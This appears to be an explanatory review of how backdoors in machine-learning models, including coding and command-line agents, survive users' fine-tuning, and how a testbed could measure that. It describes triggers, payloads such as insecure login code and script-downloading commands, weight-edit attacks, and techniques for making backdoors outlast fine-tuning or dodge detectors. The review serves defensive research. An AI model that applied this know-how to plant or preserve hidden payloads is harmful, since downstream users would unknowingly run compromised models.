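# How backdoors survive fine-tuning, and what a shared testbed for comparing them would need

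## Trojaned checkpoints and what happens to them after release

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a sticker on a road sign or just the length of the text. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. On all other inputs the model works much as it would without the backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem.

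Few users train a model from scratch. Most download weights, the numbers that training produces, from a public repository such as Hugging Face and fine-tune them for their own tasks. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the backdoor, so it sometimes removes the backdoor and sometimes leaves it almost intact. Researchers have studied this since 2017 and still have no general rule for predicting which will happen, partly because their experiments differ in so many ways at once.

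A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights, and a trojaned checkpoint is one that contains a backdoor. Putting the backdoor in is called insertion. In a hypothetical case, a stranger takes an open language model that writes code and trains it a little further on ordinary programming exercises mixed with a few hundred doctored ones. Each doctored exercise pairs a request that mentions a made-up company, Norvane, with code for a login page that skips the password check. The stranger then saves the weights, which now contain the backdoor.

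Before uploading the checkpoint, the stranger writes 200 test requests that mention Norvane, and 190 of the answers lack the password check. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears, is 95%. Requests that don't mention Norvane get normal code. The stranger then uploads the checkpoint to a repository, along with a description and good benchmark scores. An insurance firm downloads it and fine-tunes it, continuing the training on its own examples, none of which mentions Norvane. If the stranger could rerun the 200 requests on the firm's version, the payload might appear 190 times, 76 times, or never. At 76, the ASR is 38%, and the retention ratio, the new rate divided by the old, is 0.4. The firm cannot run this test because it doesn't know the trigger.

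*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The trigger was the length of the input, and the payload was a leak of the system prompt, the operator's private instructions to the model. The researchers inserted the backdoor using programming examples, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news stories by topic. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

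### How the backdoor gets in

The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) defines a trojaned model G by comparing it with a clean model F. In this definition, G(x) = F(x) for any input x without the trigger, and G(x) = R, the payload, for any input with it. Real backdoors only approximate this. The definition applies however the attacker turns F into G, and there are two main ways to do so.

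One is poisoned training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the payload, as the stranger did with Norvane, and the model learns the pairing during ordinary training. This can take very few examples. Li and colleagues describe an attack on a face-recognition system that needed only five poisoned samples in a training set of 600,000 images when the trigger was one specific image, and 50 when it was a pattern such as a pair of glasses. Someone inspecting the data may not notice anything odd, because "clean-label" attacks keep every label correct.

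The attacker's other route is to change some of the weights in a finished checkpoint directly and save it again. Researchers have long treated this as possible in principle, but in 2020 Li and colleagues still listed doing it without the original training data as one of the field's unsolved problems.

*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, shows how small such an edit can now be. Their technique, Lazarus, came out of Microsoft in November 2026. It alters fewer than ten dormant neurons, units whose removal barely changes the model's predictions, and the only retraining is a short adjustment of the altered weights. The target is an agent, a language model with access to tools, so the text it produces can run as a command. A short payload is enough because one command can fetch and start a much longer program. With seven of its more than 12,000 neurons altered, Nemotron-Terminal-8B,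 a model for command-line work, produced the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the untriggered ones. Results were weaker on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, at 51% when the attacker had 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

Standard benchmarks did little to reveal the edits. The clean Qwen model solved 46.6% of 88 command-line tasks and the edited versions solved 42.0%, or 41 tasks against 37, with one attempt at each. A gap that small could easily be chance. The attack figures record how often the model predicts the payload in stored transcripts, and Zeng and colleagues call for further tests in which triggered agents act freely. The figures also describe the checkpoint before any fine-tuning by a user, so a high ASR does not show whether the changes to seven neurons would survive it.

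Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, thought the "sleeper agent" framing went beyond the evidence. His criticism seems fair as to the present danger, but it matters less to the question of what can be hidden in a checkpoint.

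The edit is much easier to find with the original weights available. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot, so a direct comparison should reveal the edit. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's report that reliable detection requires this comparison. Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that works without the original. It caught 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). These results are good for an experiment, but the false alarm rate is too high for a public repository. If one checkpoint in a thousand carried such an edit, the detector would raise roughly a hundred false alarms for each edit it found. Every edited checkpoint in the test also came from the same technique applied to the same three base models. An attacker who knew what the detector looked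 for would presumably do something else, as Kirkwood also pointed out.

Comparing a checkpoint with its original only works if the original is clean and the user knows which model it was. If the backdoor entered through poisoned data before the first release, there is no clean original to compare with.

### What users do to a model they download

The insurance firm's fine-tuning is an example of a downstream update, which is any later change to the weights by someone who does not know about the backdoor. Several common kinds of update change the weights in quite different ways.

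Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The user shows the model new examples, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference, repeating this many thousands of times. A weight may still end up close to its starting value if the new examples give no reason to change it.

Many users lack the resources to update all of a model's weights, or see no need to. Some freeze part of the network and train only the remaining layers. Any part of the backdoor in the frozen layers stays exactly as the attacker left it, although the retrained layers may stop responding to it. Others train an adapter. LoRA, the best-known kind, freezes all the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so a trojaned base model remains intact. Whether the payload still appears depends on how the adapter changes the model's output.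 The adapter is stored in a separate file that people can share on its own, and it can itself carry a backdoor.

In replay, users mix some of the old training data into the new, because a model trained only on new material tends to forget what it could do before. Even clean old data may help preserve a backdoor, since it pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour in general. If the attacker supplied the old data along with the model, some of it may contain the trigger, in which case the user unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model a second time.

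Merging involves no training. The user combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them, hoping to get the skills of each. The payload then has to work alongside weights that weren't in the model the attacker tested.

Reinforcement learning trains the model without giving it example answers to copy. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the trigger never comes up during those attempts, the payload never appears and so never lowers the score. Training can still alter the backdoor by accident as it changes the rest of the model.

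As Zeng and colleagues note, the file that people run is often not the original release. It may be a fine-tune, a merge, or a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. A checkpoint might go through three such changes, made by three people who have never spoken to one another.

All of them differ from removal, in which someone suspects a backdoor and trains or edits the model to destroy it, whereas the firm in the example is only trying to process claims.

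### What the attacker can and cannot do

The question of whether a backdoor survives assumes an attacker who acts before release and controls nothing afterwards. *When the World Lies* (2026) states this assumption clearly for world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action so that a planner can choose between actions. The attacker may train or fine-tune the model before the victim gets it, but then has no further access and no control over the victim's data, goals, reward function or evaluation. The victim never trains on anything that the attacker supplied or that contains the trigger. For agents, Zeng and colleagues add that the attacker does not control the system prompt or the software around the model.

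The condition about training data matters most. If the insurance firm's own examples had included a few Norvane requests with the password check missing, nobody could tell from a high ASR afterwards whether the old backdoor had survived or the firm had built a new one.

The trigger still has to reach the model. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, observe that a good trigger is rare in normal use, so that it does not go off by accident, and easy for the attacker to produce on demand. If the trigger is a date, the attacker does not have to supply it. The attacker also does not have to be the person who uploads the model. An attacker could get the same access to the weights through a stolen account, a compromised storage system or a job at the company that trains the model.

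An attacker who expects users to fine-tune the model can still test backdoors against fine-tuning before release and choose one that survives it well.

### Where the question came from

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, ran the experiment that made backdoor survival a research question. They trained a network to classify U.S. traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs, and poisoned the training data so that it misclassified signs bearing a small sticker. One version classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Another, trained to give stickered signs a random wrong label, classified only 1.3% of them correctly.

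Gu and colleagues then simulated an unsuspecting user who downloads the U.S. network and adapts it to recognize five classes of Swedish signs. The user applies transfer learning with partial freezing, which means keeping the convolutional layers, the early part of the network that picks out visual features, and retraining the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. As a control, they put a U.S. network without the backdoor through the same steps.

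| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest U.S. network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the trojaned U.S. network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the trojaned U.S. network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the trojaned network's by 13.3. Without the clean network as a control, a reader could not tell how much of the drop came from the backdoor and how much from a sticker covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues also include this control in their definition of success, which requires the retrained trojaned network to give different outputs on triggered inputs than a clean network retrained in the same way. The trojaned network was more accurate on signs without the sticker, so a user comparing the two by accuracy would have picked it.

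The backdoor survived through neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present. The user had frozen these neurons, so they still responded to the sticker in the Swedish network. When the researchers multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by 20 before release, the backdoor did more damage, but clean accuracy also fell somewhat. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this amplified version.

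So a backdoor can survive transfer learning, but this one lost most of its effect. The U.S. network with random wrong labels failed on nearly every stickered sign, while the Swedish network derived from it still classified 61.6% of stickered Swedish signs correctly. The comparison is loose because the two tasks have different numbers of classes. Still, it explains an apparent contradiction in the 2020 survey by Li and colleagues. They write that the backdoor "still survives after transfer learning" when they describe the threat, but in their list of open problems they write that fine-tuning a few layers can make a backdoor ineffective, citing *BadNets*. Both statements fit the Swedish result, since the first is about whether the backdoor survives and the second is about how much effect it keeps.

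That list included persistence through fine-tuning and the fair comparison of attacks and defences, which was difficult because models and datasets varied so much between studies. Karra and colleagues made the same complaint about comparisons that year. They found published results hard to replicate because nobody had standardised the training or the poisoning, and they thought it unclear whether a finding about one trigger and one insertion method would apply to others. Their software helps with replication by generating trojaned models in bulk from a recorded configuration, but the attacker still decides what ASR counts as a successful trojan.

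Six years on, researchers are asking the question about agents. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) treats the harmless training that developers add to a backdoored agent as a supply-chain problem, and aims to help developers judge how far such training protects them. The team plans to avoid releasing its backdoored models. This caution is reasonable, but it prevents other researchers from testing different kinds of fine-tuning on the same weights.

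## What persistence means and how it is measured

A backdoor persists through a downstream update if the trigger still produces the payload afterwards, even though the update contained no triggered examples. Because the link between trigger and payload has to survive, the payload must appear more often with the trigger than without it, and more often than in a clean control that went through the same update. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition.

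A backdoor is persistent only relative to a particular update. The Norvane backdoor might survive the insurance firm's fine-tuning but not a bank's, so surviving the first would not make it persistent in general.

### The formulas

For n test inputs that contain the trigger:

ASR = (triggered inputs on which the payload appears) / n

The same inputs without the trigger give the false trigger rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the payload appears anyway. The retention ratio and the control-adjusted ASR each compare two values of the ASR:

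Retention ratio = ASR after the update / ASR before the update

Control-adjusted ASR = ASR of the trojaned model − ASR of the clean control

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed subtracting the clean model's payload rate from the trojaned model's for text classifiers. They take the absolute value of the difference, which would credit the attack even if the trojaned model produced the payload less often than the clean one. Keeping the sign is therefore better for measuring persistence. The clean model also has to go through the downstream update, because fine-tuning can change how often it produces the payload.

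Even the plain ASR depends on whether the evaluator counts runs or prompts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small language models from scratch on web text that included 0.1% poisoned documents, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They ran each test prompt 32 times. In the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, the payload appeared in 50.9% of all runs, but 92.7% of prompts produced it at least once, and either figure can be called the ASR.

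There is no simple way to convert between the share of runs that produce the payload and the share of prompts that produce it at least once. With a different trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks, the payload appeared in 1.8% of runs. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the payload at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

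The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on where the trigger is placed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports an ASR of 20% for a fine-tuned coding agent when the trigger was at a random point in the session, and 2% when it was at the first possible point. A retention ratio only makes sense if the inputs, trigger placement, number of attempts and scoring rule are the same before and after fine-tuning.

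### What can be mistaken for persistence

A backdoor's ASR at release poorly predicts its ASR after fine-tuning, even when it starts high. Cui and colleagues poisoned three small models with a method they call BadNet-CE, which tunes the trigger to make the payload as likely as possible. All three models had an ASR of 100% at first. After clean fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the ASR was 91% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 77% on LLaMA3.2-1B and 4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

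Resistance to deliberate removal is also a separate property, though removal can be hard to distinguish from ordinary fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues call their first round of fine-tuning "clean-up". It uses clean examples of the task that the attacker poisoned, and they present it partly as a defence and partly as the worst case for the attacker. Their second round, on maths and programming, is closer to what an unsuspecting user would do, although for the two larger models they mixed in 2,000 clean film reviews.

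Sometimes a clean model produces the payload too. Shen and colleagues tested backdoors that have a writing style as their trigger. The attacker rewrites a film review as poetry, and the trojaned classifier assigns it the attacker's chosen label. A trojaned BERT, an older language model, gave that label to 93.35% of the rewritten reviews, but a clean BERT gave it to 79.45%, so the backdoor added about 14 percentage points. With a trigger made of inserted words, the trojaned model's rate was 100% and the clean model's was 8.92%. Shen and colleagues attribute the high clean rate partly to odd text unlike anything in the training data, and partly to rewriting that changed the review's sentiment, which made the attacker's label correct.

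This can make the retention ratio misleading. If fine-tuning completely erased the poetry backdoor and left the model at the clean rate, the ASR would fall from 93.35% to 79.45%. The ratio would be 0.85, so the backdoor would look highly persistent even though it was gone. *BITE* (2022), which presents another text backdoor, avoids part of the problem by testing only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label. That stops correct answers from counting as successes, but it doesn't help if the trigger text makes a clean model misclassify the input.

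A low ASR can also mislead, because the link between trigger and payload may be dormant. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained, 2.9% of prompts produced the payload after pretraining and 55.9% did after clean supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the test could hardly detect what it had learned about the trigger. The resulting retention ratio of about 19 is useless as a measure of survival. For BadNet-CE on Qwen2.5-1.5B, clean-up cut the ASR from 100% to 4%, but the second round of clean fine-tuning raised it to 17%.

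An attacker can make a backdoor dormant on purpose. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor whose ASR stays low because the training data includes camouflage examples that suppress it. Machine unlearning deletes the influence of chosen training examples, and the ASR rises when unlearning is applied to the camouflage examples.

An evaluator can tell a dormant link from an erased one by briefly retraining the trojaned model and giving the clean control the same training. If the payload returns in the trojaned model sooner than it appears in the control, the link was dormant. If it returns no sooner, the link is erased as far as that test can detect.

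*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that takes both images and text. The researchers applied several removal methods, then retrained each treated model on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. With earlier methods, the ASR returned to a high level after as few as 50 examples, while the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, slowed the recovery substantially. The comparison included an undefended model but not one that had never had the backdoor. Fifty poisoned examples may be enough to teach a clean model the backdoor, so the test cannot fully distinguish a reactivated link from a relearned one. Retraining on clean examples avoids this problem, though it may fail to reactivate a link that a few triggered examples would.

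### Two attacks and two rankings

Cui and colleagues also tested BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into the weights. Its results on LLaMA3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, compare with those of BadNet-CE as follows.

| Attack | ASR at release | ASR after clean-up | Retention ratio after clean-up | ASR after maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 0.77 | 29% |
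| BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 1.08 (printed as 100%) | 55% |

After clean-up, BadEdit has the higher retention ratio and BadNet-CE the higher ASR. For a user about to deploy the model, the ASR matters more, since 77 in 100 triggered requests would set off BadNet-CE's payload, against 53 for BadEdit's. Someone studying what fine-tuning does to a backdoor would care more about the ratio, because clean-up did not reduce BadEdit's ASR. Reporting only one of these measures would therefore determine which of the two attacks ranked higher. Cui and colleagues report both and note that BadEdit's low ASR limits its practical use. Their own attack, P-Trojan, stayed at 100% throughout, so it ranks first on either measure. They also appear to cap the ratio at 100%, which hides any increase.

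The control-adjusted ASR might again lead to a different conclusion, but it can't be calculated because the results table has a dash in place of the clean model's ASR. This matters most for BadEdit. The attacks that poison training data all use the payload "sorry, I cannot answer that", which a clean model would hardly ever say about a film review. For BadEdit, the researchers followed that method's original setup, so its payload may have been different. If it was one of the two sentiment labels, a clean model would give that label to roughly half of a balanced set of reviews. BadEdit's ASR after fine-tuning is between 48% and 55% on all three models and after both rounds, about what we would expect if no backdoor were left. This is only a suspicion, but testing a clean model would have settled it with little extra work.

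### Following the model through the update

By the last column of the table, BadEdit also has the higher ASR. A study that stopped after clean-up and one that continued through maths and code would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack leaves the more active backdoor, even though both reported their results correctly.

Whatever the attack, measuring the attack success rate (ASR) only at the end of training doesn't show how it changed during the run. A backdoor that collapses in the first 50 steps and one that holds for most of the run can end at the same ASR, but a user who trained for half as long would get very different models. The ASR can also go up and down, as it did during supervised fine-tuning in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, so stopping slightly earlier or later can change the result.

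Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, deal with the same weakness in a different problem. They built their framework to measure resistance to harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains an open model on dangerous material to recover knowledge that its developers had tried to remove. They fine-tune for 500 steps and test the model at the start and after every 100 steps. At each step t they compute a tamper resistance score, and then integrate it over the whole run of T steps:

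TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

Safety(t) is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the curve of scores, which the researchers estimate from the six test points. The published values run from 0.145 to 0.358. They fit the formula only if the researchers divided by T, since the undivided integrals would be between about 70 and 180, so each value is effectively an average score over the run.

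The score multiplies the two factors so that a model that stays safe but stops working can't score well. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called TAR averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability, and came last of the eleven models.

Using this for backdoors means changing several parts. The fine-tuning data has to be harmless and free of triggers. The control-adjusted ASR replaces the safety score, so a clean control has to go through the same training and take the same tests at the same steps. The result is then:

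Average persistence = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [ASR of trojaned model(t) − ASR of clean control(t)] dt

A high value is now bad for the user, whereas a high TRI is good. Capability should probably be reported alongside the product, not included in it, because otherwise a low value could mean either that the backdoor was gone or that the whole model was broken.

An average over time still doesn't show whether the backdoor is active at the end of training. An ASR of 100% for the first half of training and zero for the second averages 50%, the same as a steady 50%, but only the steady case leaves an active backdoor in the deployed model. So papers also have to report the final ASR and the full curve.

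Training steps aren't a uniform unit either, because the number of examples per step, the batch size, can vary. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for Llama 3.1 8B, its TRI fell from 0.314 to 0.292. The change is small compared with the full range of differences between models, as they note, but it would be enough to move Llama below a neighbouring model in their ranking that scored 0.297.

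### Sampling error and differences between training runs

An ASR is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If the true rate is p and the evaluator tests n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an ASR of 50% on 100 prompts, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. The difference between two such results has a standard error of about 7 points, so a difference of less than 14 points could be due to chance.

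Samples of this size are fairly common. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* uses 100 triggered cases with one attempt at each, so the true rate behind its 20% result could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Even zero successes in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at which a backdoor would still work in an agent that handles thousands of requests.

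Ratios are even noisier, because the numerator and denominator both have sampling error. Cui and colleagues report every ASR as a whole percentage, which suggests they used 100 test prompts. If so, and if the two samples were independent, the 95% interval for BadEdit's ratio of 1.08 is roughly 0.8 to 1.4, so we can't tell whether clean-up weakened the backdoor, strengthened it or had no effect.

More prompts shrink this error, and with 1,000 of them the interval around 50% is about 3 points each way. However, the result still describes only one checkpoint. A number called the seed controls the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The same recipe with a different seed gives a different checkpoint, in which the backdoor may be much stronger or weaker.

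Hu and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter agent with three seeds and tested each version on 995 prompts. At the end of training, the share of prompts that produced the payload at least once averaged 51.9%, but it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across seeds. Sampling error on 995 prompts is about 3 points either way, so it explains almost none of this 59-point gap. With only one seed, they might have reported 24% or 84%, with a narrow confidence interval that didn't reflect the variation between seeds. Their clean controls never produced the payload, so the spread comes from the backdoor itself.

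With k independently trained checkpoints, n prompts for each and a standard deviation s between checkpoints, the variance of the average ASR is approximately:

s²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)

Increasing n reduces only the second term. For these three agents s is about 0.30, so an estimate from a single agent would typically be off by about 30 points, whether it used a thousand prompts or a million. The number of checkpoints needed for a comparison depends on s, and three runs give only a rough estimate of s.

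Fine-tuning one trojaned checkpoint ten times shows how much the update varies, but all ten copies come from the same insertion, which may have produced an unusually durable or fragile backdoor by chance. To generalise about an attack, researchers have to repeat the insertion too.

### Hard cases

Suppose that after the insurance firm's fine-tuning the word "Norvane" no longer has an effect, but "Norvane Ltd" still produces the login page without a password check. The ASR for the original trigger is zero, so by the strict definition that link has not persisted, but the firm still has a backdoor. A sensible approach is to define the trigger from the outset as a family of inputs and report the ASR separately for the exact trigger and for the family.

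Models seem to learn triggers as families in some cases. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment responded to file paths absent from the poisoned data 92.0% of the time, and to those in the data 92.2% of the time. The evaluator should still fix the list of trigger variants before the update and run it on the clean control, because someone who tries enough near misses afterwards will eventually find one that produces the payload by accident.

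A payload can weaken by appearing on fewer inputs or by appearing in a milder form. The first lowers the ASR and counts as partial persistence, and there is little reason to reduce it to a yes or no. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) sorts outcomes into categories that include "persist", "partial" and "erased", but the cut-offs depend on the data being scored. The threshold for "persist" is 15% for saved records of what the agent did and 50% for the test environment's own success figures. A backdoor with an ASR of 30% would therefore be "persist" under the first rule and "partial" under the second.

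The milder form is harder to catch. If the model now checks the password but accepts any password longer than three characters, a scoring rule that looks for a missing check will record a failure, although the login page is still insecure. The evaluator can grade the severity of each output or, where the payload is a fixed text, measure how likely the model finds it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* does the latter with a quantity called backdoor loss:

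Backdoor loss = −(average log-probability of the payload, given the triggered input)

A rising loss on the payload shows that its link to the trigger is weakening before the attack success rate (ASR) falls. But the loss tracks only one exact wording, so it would miss a payload that the model had learned to phrase differently.

An update can also damage the whole model. If the firm trains so aggressively that the model can no longer write working code, the payload disappears too, and an ASR of zero gives very little information about the backdoor. A broken model can also have a high ASR. Huang and colleagues found six adapter-trained models with an ASR of 100% that completed between 0% and 8% of their ordinary tasks. Inserting the backdoor caused that damage, rather than a later update, but the figures show that the ASR alone is not enough to identify a broken model. If a broken model produces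 the payload on every input, with or without the trigger, its ASR is 100% even though there is no longer a link between trigger and payload that could persist.

The evaluator therefore needs the attack success rate, the false trigger rate, and ordinary task performance for both the backdoored model and the clean control. If both models have lost their abilities, it is fair to conclude that the update was too destructive to test persistence. A short round of clean training that restores those abilities may then show whether the backdoor also returns.

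## Why clean fine-tuning erases some backdoors and spares others

Clean fine-tuning affects a backdoor only as a side effect of learning the user's task. It can strengthen the payload, weaken it or leave it unchanged. For a single training step, basic calculus gives the condition for each outcome.

### The effect of one training step

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights. The clean loss C(θ) measures the model's error on the user's examples, and the backdoor loss B(θ) is low when the payload is likely on triggered inputs. Each loss has a gradient, written ∇, with one number per weight: the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a short distance against the clean gradient. The step size h, also called the learning rate, sets how far:

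θ_new = θ − h ∇C(θ)

For a small move, the change in the backdoor loss is roughly the backdoor gradient times the move:

B(θ_new) − B(θ) ≈ ∇B(θ) · (θ_new − θ) = −h ∇B(θ) · ∇C(θ)

The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step that helps the user's task also lowers the backdoor loss, so the backdoor gets stronger. If it is zero, the backdoor stays the same, and if it is negative, the backdoor gets weaker.

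A model with two weights can show all three outcomes. On an ordinary input its output is w₁, which starts at 0, and the user's target is 0.5. The clean loss is (w₁ − 0.5)², so its gradient at the start is (−1, 0). A gradient step of h = 0.1 raises w₁ to 0.1 and leaves w₂ at its starting value of 0.8. On triggered inputs the attacker wants an output of 1, so the backdoor loss is (output − 1)². The table compares three backdoors that differ only in how the triggered output depends on w₁. Each starts with a triggered output of 0.8 and a backdoor loss of 0.04.

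| Output on triggered inputs | Backdoor gradient | Dot product | Predicted change in backdoor loss | Actual change | Backdoor loss once w₁ reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ + w₁ | (−0.4, −0.4) | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| w₂ | (0, −0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| w₂ − w₁ | (0.4, −0.4) | −0.4 | +0.04 | +0.05 | 0.49 |

The user's training is identical in every row, so the different outcomes come entirely from how the backdoor uses the weights.

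The prediction is off by 0.01 in two rows because it ignores curvature, the change in the gradient as the weights move. The missing term is (h²/2) ∇C · H∇C, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of B. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first-order effect but quadruples the curvature term. Curvature matters most for a backdoor that already works perfectly. If w₂ started at 1, the backdoor loss and its gradient would both be zero, so the formula would predict no change in any row. But the step would raise the loss by 0.01 for both backdoors that depend on w₁, including the one that the table shows getting stronger.

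Language models have a milder version of this problem. Their loss never reaches zero, but for a one-token payload with probability p, the gradient at the model's output shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. A backdoor with an ASR of 100% therefore starts with a small gradient, and the first-order formula is of little use here. The loss can also rise for some time before the ASR falls, because the model still produces the payload while it remains the most likely output. Two backdoors with an ASR of 100% may have very different margins, which probably helps explain why the ASR at release predicts survival so badly.

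The last column of the table shows what happens if the user keeps training until the clean loss is zero. For the backdoor with output w₂ + w₁, its loss falls to zero when w₁ reaches 0.2, then climbs to 0.09 as the output overshoots. The positive dot product at release poorly predicted this final result. To predict it, researchers would have to add up the effects of every weight update the training software actually makes. Adam, a widely used training method, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the weights don't move exactly against the gradient.

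### Preparing a backdoor for the user's training

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, turned the first-order formula into an attack. Ordinary poisoning makes the backdoor loss low at release, but the attacker needs it to be low after someone else fine-tunes the model. Solving this exactly would require simulating the user's whole training run repeatedly. Instead, they added a penalty that applies whenever the dot product between the backdoor gradient and an estimate of the user's gradient is negative. They also gave the trigger words an initial internal representation similar to that of words the model already links to the target label.

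They tested the attack on BERT with three classification tasks. Almost every backdoor survived standard fine-tuning on SST-2 film reviews. Even plain poisoning kept an ASR of 100% when the attacker had the user's own data, or Yelp or Amazon reviews as a substitute. With IMDb film reviews as the substitute, plain poisoning kept an ASR of only 14.5%, but adding the penalty raised it to 99.8%.

The result changed when Kurita and colleagues repeated the test with harsher fine-tuning, using smaller batches and a learning rate 2.5 times as high. A clean model fine-tuned the same way gave the target label to 6.3% of triggered reviews.

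| Data available to the attacker | Plain poisoning | With the gradient penalty | With both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own data | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

With Yelp and Amazon data, the penalty alone did worse than plain poisoning. This counts against an attack built on the first-order formula, but it is not very surprising, because the penalty constrains the dot product only at the released weights and only for an estimate of the user's gradient. A learning rate 2.5 times as high makes each step's first-order effect 2.5 times as large and its curvature effect 6.25 times as large. When Kurita and colleagues changed one setting at a time, raising the learning rate cut the combined attack's ASR from 100% to 65%. Smaller batches left it at 99.7%, and replacing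 Adam with plain gradient descent made no difference.

The attacks failed differently on spam detection. With the user's own data and standard fine-tuning, the penalised attack had an ASR of 0.4%, the same as the clean model. Plain poisoning reached 97.1%, but the classifier's performance on ordinary email collapsed, so a user would probably not have kept it. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam is hard to disguise because its signals, such as repeated talk of getting rich quickly, are so strong.

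### Rare triggers and early layers

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or part of a word. If a trigger word never occurs in the user's fine-tuning data, the gradient for its embedding is close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes it. This is why attackers favour rare words. Kurita and colleagues point out that fine-tuning would probably overwrite the embedding of a common word.

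To survive fine-tuning, a trigger only has to be rare in the user's data. Kurita and colleagues got an attack success rate of 100% with the names of five technology companies, which seldom come up in film reviews. "Norvane" would also be safe from erasure at the insurance firm, but not at a company whose programming examples mention Norvane and check passwords properly.

Using rare tokens as triggers protects their embeddings from clean fine-tuning, but not the layers that turn those embeddings into a payload. In the harsher test, changing only the trigger embeddings gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 38.6%, against 63.1% for the full attack. Cui and colleagues also used rare tokens as triggers when they tested plain poisoning, but one round of clean fine-tuning cut the ASR on LLaMA3.2-1B from 87% to 4%.

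A backdoor's depth in the network may also affect whether it survives. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, assume that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, because early layers process language in a general way and upper layers adapt to the task. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss at the top of the network, so it mainly changes the upper layers, where fine-tuning can undo it. Their attack instead trains the output of every layer to respond to the trigger.

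After fine-tuning on SST-2 at a high learning rate, the layerwise backdoor had an attack success rate of 56.5%, compared with 12.0% for plain poisoning, 18.0% for Kurita and colleagues' gradient penalty and 8.9% for a clean model. When the attacker had access only to IMDb reviews, the layerwise backdoor's rate was still 51.0%.

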